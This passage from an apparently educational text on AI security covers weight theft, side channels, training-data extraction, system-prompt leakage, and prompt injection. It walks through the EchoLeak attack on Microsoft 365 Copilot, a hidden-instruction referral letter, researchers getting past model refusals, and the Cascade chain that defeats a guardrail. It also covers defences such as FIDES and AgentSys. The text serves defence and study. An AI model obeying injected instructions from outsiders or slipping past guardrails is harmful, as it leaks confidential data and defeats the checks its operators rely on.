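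The companies made these measurements themselves, and even a large percentage cut can leave many exchanges. A 90% cut in Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

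Copyists can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. The sources behind the GPT-6 Astra allegation likewise claim that Anthropic's restrictions drove the Chinese companies to OpenAI. One provider's success in blocking copyists may therefore overstate how much copying has stopped overall. Account checks also cannot take back a genuine customer's conversation if a reseller recorded and sold it.

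## Theft and leaks of weights, training data and prompts

Someone who copies the weights file gets the model itself, rather than the imitation a rival could make by training on the hospital service's answers. The labelled scans, the vendor's instructions to its language model, and any confidential text that hospital staff type into that model can also leak.

| Asset | Who loses | How it usually escapes | Can anyone undo the loss? |
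|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor | Through the software stack, or with an insider | No, though a better model makes the stolen one less valuable |
| Labelled training scans | The vendor and the patients | From the data layer, or from a model that has memorised them | No |
| Instructions to the language model | The vendor | From the data layer, when the model repeats its input | Partly, by writing new ones |
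| Confidential text typed by staff | The hospital, and sometimes patients | From the data layer, as a user's input | Only if the recipient deletes every copy |

### Intellectual property and privacy

When IP leaks, a company loses the value of something it kept secret, while a breach of privacy exposes facts about a person. Either can happen without the other. For example, a rival could obtain the design of a vendor's medical model without affecting any patient, and a nurse could look up a neighbour's scan out of curiosity without the vendor losing anything of commercial value.

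A single leak can both breach privacy and expose intellectual property. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes its report-drafting model on 100,000 old radiology reports, and the model later reproduces one of them word for word, including the patient's name. The leak reveals the patient's private information and part of a collection that the vendor's competitors would pay for. The vendor may prefer to keep quiet about its own loss, but in many countries it would have to tell the patient.

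Surveys of risk often group the loss of privacy with the loss of confidential intellectual property. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest, 26% acknowledged a risk of "loss of privacy", but this category includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, so the figure does not show how many companies were referring to their own secrets. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems were acknowledged by 15%. For the 1,000 largest companies, the estimates were 11.6% for loss of privacy and 2.4% for security vulnerabilities. Companies may also manage risks that they do not mention in public documents.

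### Why thieves want the weights file

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training, which someone who steals only the source code or the training data still has to pay. The thief needs little more than a program to run the weights, and free software supports the standard designs that many models use.

The weights file is also small enough to carry on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. A thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

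Once copies circulate, the owner cannot recall them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but nothing comparable exists for weights. (Companies that publish their weights deliberately, as Meta later did, have nothing to lose in this way.)

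RAND, an American research institute, published the standard early study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. RAND judged that the highest level was not yet achievable.

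In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Such a limit is effective because weights are much larger than the model's answers. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company time to notice. A thief can shorten the copying time by storing each weight less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

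Listed companies also describe the risk to investors. Meta's annual report of January 2026 warns that "valuable intellectual property including source code, model weights, and other assets" could be compromised. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reprints this passage and its April replacement. The January version says that Meta's AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities, and the April version says they "have introduced" them. Hackers had begun using Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts earlier in April, but the new passage doesn't mention this. Neither version says whether anyone has tried to steal Meta's weights.

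Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. The undisclosed share was between 55% and 64% for privacy incidents, but between 30% and 42% for security vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute this to US law, which requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors and counts harm to other people only if it costs the company money. If they are right, filings are more likely to warn of stolen weights than of exposed patient data. The study could not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which hold some of the most valuable weights, because they did not file such reports.

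### Side channels

A *side channel* reveals information through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes or the traces it leaves in memory. An observer can learn something from these by-products even when the program gives correct answers and the encryption is sound.

Graphics processors have a small, fast working memory that programs use in turn. Unless the processor clears this memory first, each program can read what the last one left there. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals, in graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. To exploit it, an attacker had to be able to run programs on the same machine. On one AMD card, the attacker could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question another user put to a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy.

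Response times can reveal the text of recent prompts because many services store intermediate results from them. If a new prompt begins with the same words as a stored one, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share this store, one can test a guess about what another has written by timing the response. Response times can also give clues about a model's structure, since a model with more layers generally needs longer for each token on the same hardware.

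Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. Suppose the report-drafting service sends each word to the radiologist's screen as soon as the model produces it. The word "right" is one letter longer than "left", so someone who can watch the hospital's network may be able to tell from the packet sizes which lung the report describes.

In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, published an attack of this type called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers to recognise questions about money laundering from the size and timing of encrypted packets, and tested them on 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98%, where 100% means perfect separation from other questions. Real traffic contains a far higher proportion of unrelated conversations than their test did. The researchers estimated that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations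 for every one about money laundering, an attacker could avoid false alarms for many models but would find only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The attack identifies a conversation's topic but does not recover its text. Several providers responded by adding random amounts of filler to each packet to hide its true length.

### What a model keeps of its training data

A model can also leak its training data without anyone accessing the files. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) defines *memorisation* as the ability to reconstruct particular training data by examining the model in any way. *Extraction* is narrower and requires the model to reproduce the data in its output. Successful extraction proves memorisation, because the text must have come from the weights, but a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

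*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) gives a common formal test. A tester takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part as a prompt, and always picks the most probable next token. The rest of the passage, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, is extractable if every token matches:

xᵢ = the token x′ with the highest p(x′ | prompt, x₀ … xᵢ₋₁)

The matching passage must be long enough to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. If a model had an even chance of correctly guessing each next token of a text it had never seen, it would get five in a row right once in 32 attempts, but 50 in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

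*Membership inference* asks whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, so only its presence is news. That can be sensitive, for example if all the training scans came from a cancer clinic. The simplest test relies on the fact that training lowers the error on the examples it uses. The attacker guesses that scan x with label y was in the training data if

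L(f(x; w), y) < τ

where τ is a threshold. But some scans are so easy that any model would do well on them. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed a better test, in which the attacker trains comparison models with and without the record and calculates

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with x) / p(ℓ | trained without x)

Here ℓ is the error of the model under attack. Suppose the comparison models have an average error of 0.1 on the scan if they trained on it and 0.5 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If the hospital's model has an error of 0.2, and the errors follow a normal distribution, Λ is about 55. Even so, if only one in 1,000 candidates was in the training data, the probability that this patient was is only about 5%.

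*Model inversion* works in the other direction and reconstructs an input from the model. The attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for the input that the model assigns most confidently to a class c:

x* = the input x with the highest F(x)[c] − λR(x)

F(x)[c] is the probability the model assigns to class c, and R(x) is a penalty for unrealistic images, weighted by λ. The danger depends on what a class represents. For the hospital's model, the result for "pneumonia" would be a blurred composite of many patients' lungs. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so the result may resemble that person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces this way in 2015.

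### Extracting books from commercial models

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models could nevertheless reproduce books. The researchers gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known method to get around the refusals.

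They calculated the share of the book recovered as m/|B|, where m is the number of words in matching passages and |B| is the number of words in the book. A passage counted as matching only if it was nearly identical to the original, in the right order and at least 100 words long. The table shows the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the repeated requests |
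|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and the researchers had chosen mainly books that another model was known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered none of it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, which does not show that it had not memorised the rest.

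Ahmed and colleagues informed the four developers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. The researchers mention no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

In a second, more controversial experiment, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full text, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Even models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced passages by unrelated authors, some longer than 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books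 were already in the weights and that fine-tuning removed the barrier to reproducing them.

Liu and colleagues' best-known figure is that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four commercial models, rejects it. A word counts as reproduced if it belongs to any run of five matching words, and the researchers pooled 100 attempts per excerpt, which gave them roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts were also detailed summaries, half as long as the original and in the same order, so they could reveal some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but shorter hints remained.

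Cooper also objected that the paper had no control for chance matches. A version of the paper now reports two controls, which put chance matches well below the main results. But the paper's own breakdown supports Cooper's main point. In the tests on unrelated authors, the models covered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the book, were in runs of more than 50 words. The share was much higher for a few books, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in such runs. The experiment is good evidence that the models have memorised long passages of some popular books, but not that they can reproduce most of a typical one.

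The distinction matters in legal disputes. People considering lawsuits asked Cooper about the paper, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people making legal claims don't always consider whether such evidence comes from a valid procedure.

A published novel isn't confidential, so extracting one from a model is a copyright problem, not IP leakage as defined here. The same mechanism could reveal a patient's radiology report or a company's internal document, but these experiments don't show how easily, because a famous book may appear in the training data many times and a radiology report probably only once.

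### System prompts and pasted secrets

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before every conversation to guide a language model's behaviour. The hospital's vendor might spend months refining one that produces well-organised reports. The model receives the prompt as text, just like the user's question, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student, obtained the instructions of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot this way, including its internal code name, Sydney. Instructing the model to keep the prompt secret makes this harder but may not always work.

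Kiribuchi and colleagues note that OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 top ten for language models. The harm from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude applications, so a company can evidently operate without keeping them secret. A leak is more dangerous if the prompt contains a password or the rules for who may see which patient's records. The vendor should keep passwords out of the prompt and have ordinary code check each user's rights, so that a leak exposes only the prompt's wording.

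Users can also give away their own secrets. In spring 2023, Korean media reported that employees in Samsung's semiconductor division had put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about 20 days. Two had pasted in program code, and a third had submitted a record of a meeting to generate minutes. Samsung soon banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices.

ChatGPT had worked as intended, and there had been no attack. At the time, OpenAI could train its models on such conversations unless the user objected, so a later model might have memorised the code. No public evidence shows that ChatGPT revealed it to anyone else. However, Samsung had lost control of the material, since it could ask OpenAI to delete the text but could not check every copy. A contract forbidding the provider to store inputs or train on them would have reduced the risk.

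### What the main protections cover

Encrypting the weights file protects it if someone steals the disk or intercepts a transfer. But the server must decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder with full control of the server can usually read them. Some processors can also keep data encrypted in memory, which protects it from other programs on the machine and even from the machine's administrator. Neither measure prevents an authorised user from extracting text through the model's answers.

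Access limits reduce the number of people and programs that can reach an asset. The vendor can require two employees to approve any copy of the weights and restrict how fast data leaves the server. These measures help most against the theft of whole files but do little to protect a system prompt of a few hundred words, which fits into a single answer.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text from the training data. Researchers have linked memorisation to repetition, so deduplication makes extraction less likely, and it requires few resources. However, a model can also memorise text it has seen only once, and removing exact copies leaves slightly altered ones in place.

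*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the result would have been nearly as likely without the record. (This ε is unrelated to the size of a pixel change.) δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To provide this guarantee, the training program caps each example's influence on each step and adds random noise before adjusting the weights.

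This limits membership inference. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the ratio Λ can't exceed e, or about 2.7, so the result of 55 in the example above would be impossible. If ε is 8, the limit is almost 3,000 and guarantees very little. The guarantee also covers only single records, so a patient with 20 scans in the training data has much weaker protection unless the vendor treats all 20 as one record. Differential privacy doesn't prevent theft of the weights, but it reduces what a thief could learn from them about any one patient.

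The noise also makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be greatest for rare cases. Limiting the influence of each scan protects patients' privacy, but it also means the model learns little from the two or three patients in the training set whose organs are mirrored. This makes it more likely to misread the scan of the next such patient.

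## Attacks that cross the layers, and other ways to sort them

The hospital's vendor can usually tell which layer is at fault by asking whether a corrected program, better training data or new weights would remove the failure. This is harder with *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction.

Suppose the model that drafts radiology reports can also search patient records and send messages. An outside clinic sends a referral letter containing an instruction, in white type that the clerk cannot see, to forward the patient's earlier reports to an outside address. The model receives the instruction with the rest of the letter and may follow it, using the hospital's messaging program. The attack arrives as data, relies on a tendency in the model's weights to follow such instructions, and does harm through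 software that works as its programmers intended.

### The Copilot leak of 2025

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. They called it EchoLeak, and its CVE number is CVE-2025-32711. The attack had four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. The wording seemed to address the employee, which helped it get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
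2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for related material and gave the model the email together with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the outsider's server.

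The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in one permitted format. The browser was set to load images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass the request on to another server. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers before the disclosure and said it knew of no affected customers.

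The email entered through the data layer, the model layer turned its text into an action, and the software stack carried the information out. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at any of the three by keeping strangers' emails out of requests that also contained internal documents, training the model to ignore instructions in emails, or correcting the link filter.

A better link filter would not stop the model from obeying strangers' emails, and the next attacker would look for another way to get data out. Training might make the model obey such emails less often but could not guarantee that it never would. Separating the emails from the documents would work whatever an email contained, but Copilot could no longer check whether a supplier's offer fits the department's budget. The three layers describe the steps of this attack well but don't show which step was at fault.

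### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

Prompt injection gets its name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many programs build database commands by joining fixed text with something a user has typed. Suppose the hospital's program looks up patients by inserting the typed surname between two quotation marks. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat it as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. An attacker may then be able to read or change the whole database.

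Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program gives the database the command with a placeholder for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database treats the surname only as a value to compare with the names on file, whatever characters it contains, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect a similar cure for language models. A model has no separate place for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and calculates

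p(next token | instructions, question, documents)

All the tokens go through the same calculation. Developers put special markers between the parts and train the model to give the instructions priority, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only a learned tendency. It may hold in almost every case and fail for an unusual wording. A correctly parameterised query doesn't depend on a learned tendency.

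David C therefore thinks that developers may never prevent prompt injection completely. He suggests treating the model as a *confused deputy*, a program with extensive rights that is tricked into using them for someone with fewer rights. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the harm it can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads material from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. While reading the clinic's letter, the hospital's model could then do only what the clinic may do.

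An agent is particularly exposed because it works in rounds, each time calling a tool, adding the result to its text, and rereading the whole text before deciding what to do next. An injected instruction can therefore take effect in any later round. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated emails, bank transfers and similar tasks. In tasks with four rounds, the attack succeeded in 60.53% of cases when the instruction first appeared in round one, 15.38% in round two, 5.88% in round three, and 0% in round four. These groups probably also contained different tasks, so repeated reading may not explain the whole difference.

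### Enforcing rules outside the model

The most convincing remedy assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and leaves the final decision about risky actions to ordinary code. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system, FIDES, which they developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives every piece of data a label that records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data. When the agent has read several pieces, it combines their labels:

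label of the text = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The symbol ⊔ means that the stricter restriction applies. If Anna and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both. The whole text is untrusted if even one of its source documents is.

Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an email, a program compares the label with a fixed policy. The policy can forbid such actions when the agent's text contains untrusted material, and forbid sending confidential data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The program doesn't judge whether the text contains an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the attack.

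On its own, such a policy would stop the hospital's agent from sending any message after it had read one outside letter. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and stores it under a name the model can use without seeing the text. The agent can file the clinic's letter in the patient's record this way, because filing the letter does not depend on its contents. If the agent needs an appointment date from the letter, a second model with no access to tools reads it, and FIDES restricts that model's answer to a fixed format. An answer in date format cannot contain an instruction, though the date could still be wrong.

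Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped all the prompt injections in AgentDojo. They found that its extra machinery made it perform 6.3% worse than a basic agent, but they measured this with the policy checks switched off, when FIDES does not prevent practical attacks. When both agents had to obey the security rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with the model GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. This shows that hiding text helps an agent work under strict rules, but neither comparison measures how much the rules themselves reduce performance.

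*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that FIDES's policy can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. When the paper applied the policy to AgentDojo through another system, FORGE, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 33.2% of ordinary tasks. With FORGE's own policy, which tracks where data came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. A much simpler defence, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results, let through 14.1% of attacks. The comparison may be unfair to FIDES, since it comes from the developers of a rival policy and may not have used all of FIDES's methods for hiding text.

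Other designs reportedly interfere less with an agent's ordinary work. In AgentSys, separate worker agents read the outside material and return only values in a fixed format. Its designers, Wen and colleagues, report that in their own tests 0.78% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% it completed without any defence. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports tests in which no attack succeeded, even when the attackers adapted to the defence. Those tests assumed a perfect policy for each task, which someone would have to write in practice.

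The Copilot leak shows why this is difficult. FIDES's labels would have marked the email as untrusted and the internal documents as confidential. But the information left through an image in an answer, so the policy would have stopped the leak only if it treated displaying an image as sending data. Enforcing rules in code still has an advantage over training the model to resist, because engineers can read the rules, find such an omission and correct it.

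### Cascade

An attacker can also combine weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software and hardware beneath it. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research papers on attacks against models, 100 CVE entries for AI software, and known attacks on hardware. They sorted these by the attacker's goal and the access required. Their system, also called Cascade, uses a language model to search for combinations that might work against a given AI service.

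Their main example is a chatbot that uses three models. The first rewords each request, which tends to spoil a carefully worded jailbreak. The second, a *guardrail*, blocks harmful requests. The third writes the answer. The attack combines three weaknesses:

- A software vulnerability lets the attacker crash the rewording model. Because the designers made this step optional, requests then skip it.
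- A hardware fault changes the guardrail's copy of the request, so that it looks harmless. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which a program on the same machine accesses parts of a memory chip so often that nearby bits flip. The answering model has its own copy, which stays unchanged.
- The jailbreak then reaches the answering model in its original wording.

The altered requests got past the guardrail in 72%, 82% or 94% of cases, depending on what the attack changed in its memory. The jailbreaks worked on 82% of the test prompts. To estimate the success of the combination, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied these rates by the probability of causing the bit flip, which they took from earlier research. One of the results is

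0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75

The estimates range from 57% to 77%. They leave out the chances of crashing the rewording model and of getting a program onto the same machine, so the range is best understood as the chance of success for an attacker who has already overcome those two serious obstacles. The multiplication also assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. Some harmful requests may have needed no bit flip. In a separate test, the guardrail blocked only 63% of the harmful requests that a small language model had failed to refuse.

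A more useful finding is that an attacker can replace each part of the combination. Several other software flaws could crash the rewording model, and an out-of-bounds write could alter the guardrail's memory without Rowhammer. Patching one flaw therefore blocks one combination but may leave many others. A design change would protect against more of them. If the chatbot refused all requests while the rewording model was down, crashing that model would cause an outage but would not help the jailbreak.

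The example also shows a gap in the three-layer scheme. The software stack includes the drivers that control the hardware, but not the memory chips, so a flipped bit doesn't clearly belong to any layer. The scheme needs either a fourth layer for hardware or a broader definition of the first.

Another combination joins prompt injection to SQL injection. It uses CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in LangChain, a framework for building applications around language models. With a crafted prompt, an attacker could make an application run a harmful command on its own database, and so plant false information for the model to retrieve later. Parameterised queries are little help if the model writes the whole command and not just a value in it. In that case, giving the application a database account with very few rights protects it better.

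### Four other classifications

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by whether an adversary caused them. It lists 11 intentional and 6 unintentional failures. They classify only four of the 11 attacks as breaking the system's ordinary access rules. Copying a model by collecting its answers, for example, doesn't break them. This distinction is useful to lawyers because computer crime laws often depend on whether access was unauthorised.

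Siva Kumar and colleagues include unintentional failures, so their taxonomy covers the pneumonia shortcut, which a catalogue of attacks would leave out. But they define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which excludes the PyTorch compiler bug because the numbers it produced were not formally correct. The bug was not an intentional failure either, since no adversary caused it.

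The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals and abilities. A researcher can use it to check whether a defence and an attack make the same assumptions, for instance that the attacker can alter training data but not labels. The taxonomy also distinguishes *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in material from a third party, from attacks by the user.

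ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, lists the steps of an attack, from gathering information about the target to causing harm. This helps a security team see where it could notice or interrupt an attack. But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the team has to re-examine its product for every new attack and understand how each component works. The hospital's vendor can't do this for a model it downloaded from someone else.

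Their own approach starts with the assets that need protection. They distinguish eight types of asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets, model parameters and test results, and nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over them. Four capabilities involve reading an asset, four involve changing it, and one involves making it unavailable. The defender lists which capability each known weakness would give an attacker, compares the list with what various attacks require, and can reuse it when a new attack appears.

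One of the nine capabilities, *contribute*, means adding something to an asset without being able to read it. Prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning need only this capability. An attacker who controls one part of an asset often has a weaker capability over the whole. For example, the attacker who wrote the Copilot email had full control over the email but could only contribute to the model's input.

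The table applies the four classifications to the Copilot leak.

| Classification | Where the Copilot leak belongs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Harvard | An intentional failure. The list predates prompt injection, and the closest entry is an altered query | Whether the attacker broke the access rules, since anyone may send an email but outsiders may not read the documents |
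| NIST | Indirect prompt injection against a deployed model, with a breach of privacy as the goal | The faults in the link filter and the browser rule |
| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence: prepare and deliver the email, get the model to act on it, collect information, send it out | Which team should make the repair |
| Asset-centred | The attacker contributes to the input, influences the output and ends up able to read part of the input | How often the model obeys such an email |

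### The objection that the four kinds of trouble overlap

The division into software vulnerabilities, unexpected behaviour, corner cases and IP leakage also has a problem, because it mixes causes, circumstances and consequences. A software vulnerability is a cause, a corner case is a circumstance in which the system fails, and a leak is a consequence. Unexpected behaviour is what someone observes, whatever caused it.

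The Copilot leak fits all four categories. The link filter had a flaw, and the model did something its designers did not intend when an employee asked an ordinary question. The filter missed an unusual but permitted way of writing links, which is a corner case. As a result, confidential documents could leak. A company that assigned each incident to one category would lose most of this information, and one that counted incidents by category might count this one four times.

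*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by recording causes and consequences separately. In its scheme, which follows an international standard for information security, a *threat* is a possible cause of harm, a *vulnerability* is the weakness it exploits, an *asset* is something of value, and *damage* is the result. Leakage of information about a model is a type of damage, whether the attacker queries the model or steals its file. In the Copilot leak, the threat would be the outsider's email, the vulnerabilities would be the model's tendency to follow the email's instructions and the faulty filter, the asset would be the documents, and the damage would be the loss of confidentiality.

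The scheme by Kawamoto and colleagues is more logical than sorting by the four kinds of trouble. However, it classifies the harm that attacks cause, so a false alarm about pneumonia that no attacker caused doesn't naturally fit.

Defenders of the four kinds can reply that each still needs different people and different tests. Programmers would correct the link filter and test it with every permitted way of writing a link. The team that trains the model would measure how often it obeys instructions in emails. Whoever is responsible for the documents would check what information can leave the company and who would notice. The reply is weaker for the corner case, which the same programmers would handle with the same test as the vulnerability. But the corner case of the patient with mirrored organs needs its own remedy, more scans of such patients.

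Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, offer some support for this reply. Their tool, developed at the Chinese company Tencent, uses a different kind of test for each of four layers:

- For servers and other infrastructure, it compares the installed software with more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities.
- For the tools that an agent can use, a language model reads the source code and descriptions and looks for flaws.
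- For the agent's behaviour, the tester holds a conversation with the running agent.
- For the model itself, it tries many jailbreaks and counts how many succeed.

A rule can establish that a server runs a vulnerable version of a program, but not whether a jailbreak will work on a model. Yang and colleagues argue mainly from the design of their own tool and divide the tests by layer, so they support the four categories only indirectly.

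The reply also works only if one incident can belong to several categories. The four kinds are then questions to ask about every failure, so an engineer who has found a flaw in the code still has to ask what the model did and what information got out. Even so, separate tests can miss problems in how components work together. In the Cascade example, the rewording model and the guardrail might each have passed their own tests. A tester could have found the weakness between them without a hardware attack, by switching off the rewording model and checking whether requests still went through.

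## What counts as a vulnerability, and how flaws are recorded and repaired

Suppose an engineer at the hospital finds two faults in the AI service. It runs an old version of TensorFlow with a known memory error, and its model misses nodules when a patient with an implant lies at an angle. She can look up the memory error under a public number, read how serious it is and install the corrected version. The fault in the model has no public number or corrected version, and it isn't obvious whom she should tell besides the vendor.

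### CVE, CWE and CVSS

A CVE number identifies one flaw in certain versions of a product. This lets people discuss a flaw and be confident that they mean the same one, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. MITRE runs the catalogue and authorises other organisations, many of them software companies, to assign numbers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the catalogue had about 140,000 entries in August 2020. It gained more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

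CVE-2018-10055 is a buffer overflow in TensorFlow's compiler. A doctored configuration file could make the compiler crash or read other data from the program's memory. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw. The hospital's security team can deal with it without understanding compilers, because scanning software compares the installed version with the catalogue.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as buffer overflow. Many CVE entries can be examples of the same type. A CWE entry helps programmers avoid a mistake, but it doesn't name a product to update.

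The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, and most answers have a fixed value. The table gives one reasonable set of answers for the TensorFlow flaw.

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access rights does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
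| Must a user do something? | Yes, load the file | 0.62 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | No | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

The first four values measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure the damage:

ease = 8.22 · 0.85 · 0.77 · 0.85 · 0.62 = 2.835

damage = 6.42 · [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)] = 5.177

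The sum is 8.012, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1. The score measures technical severity, and organisations are supposed to also consider their own circumstances when deciding what to repair first.

A flaw without a CVE number may never be listed for repair. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers.

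### A CVE number for a learning algorithm

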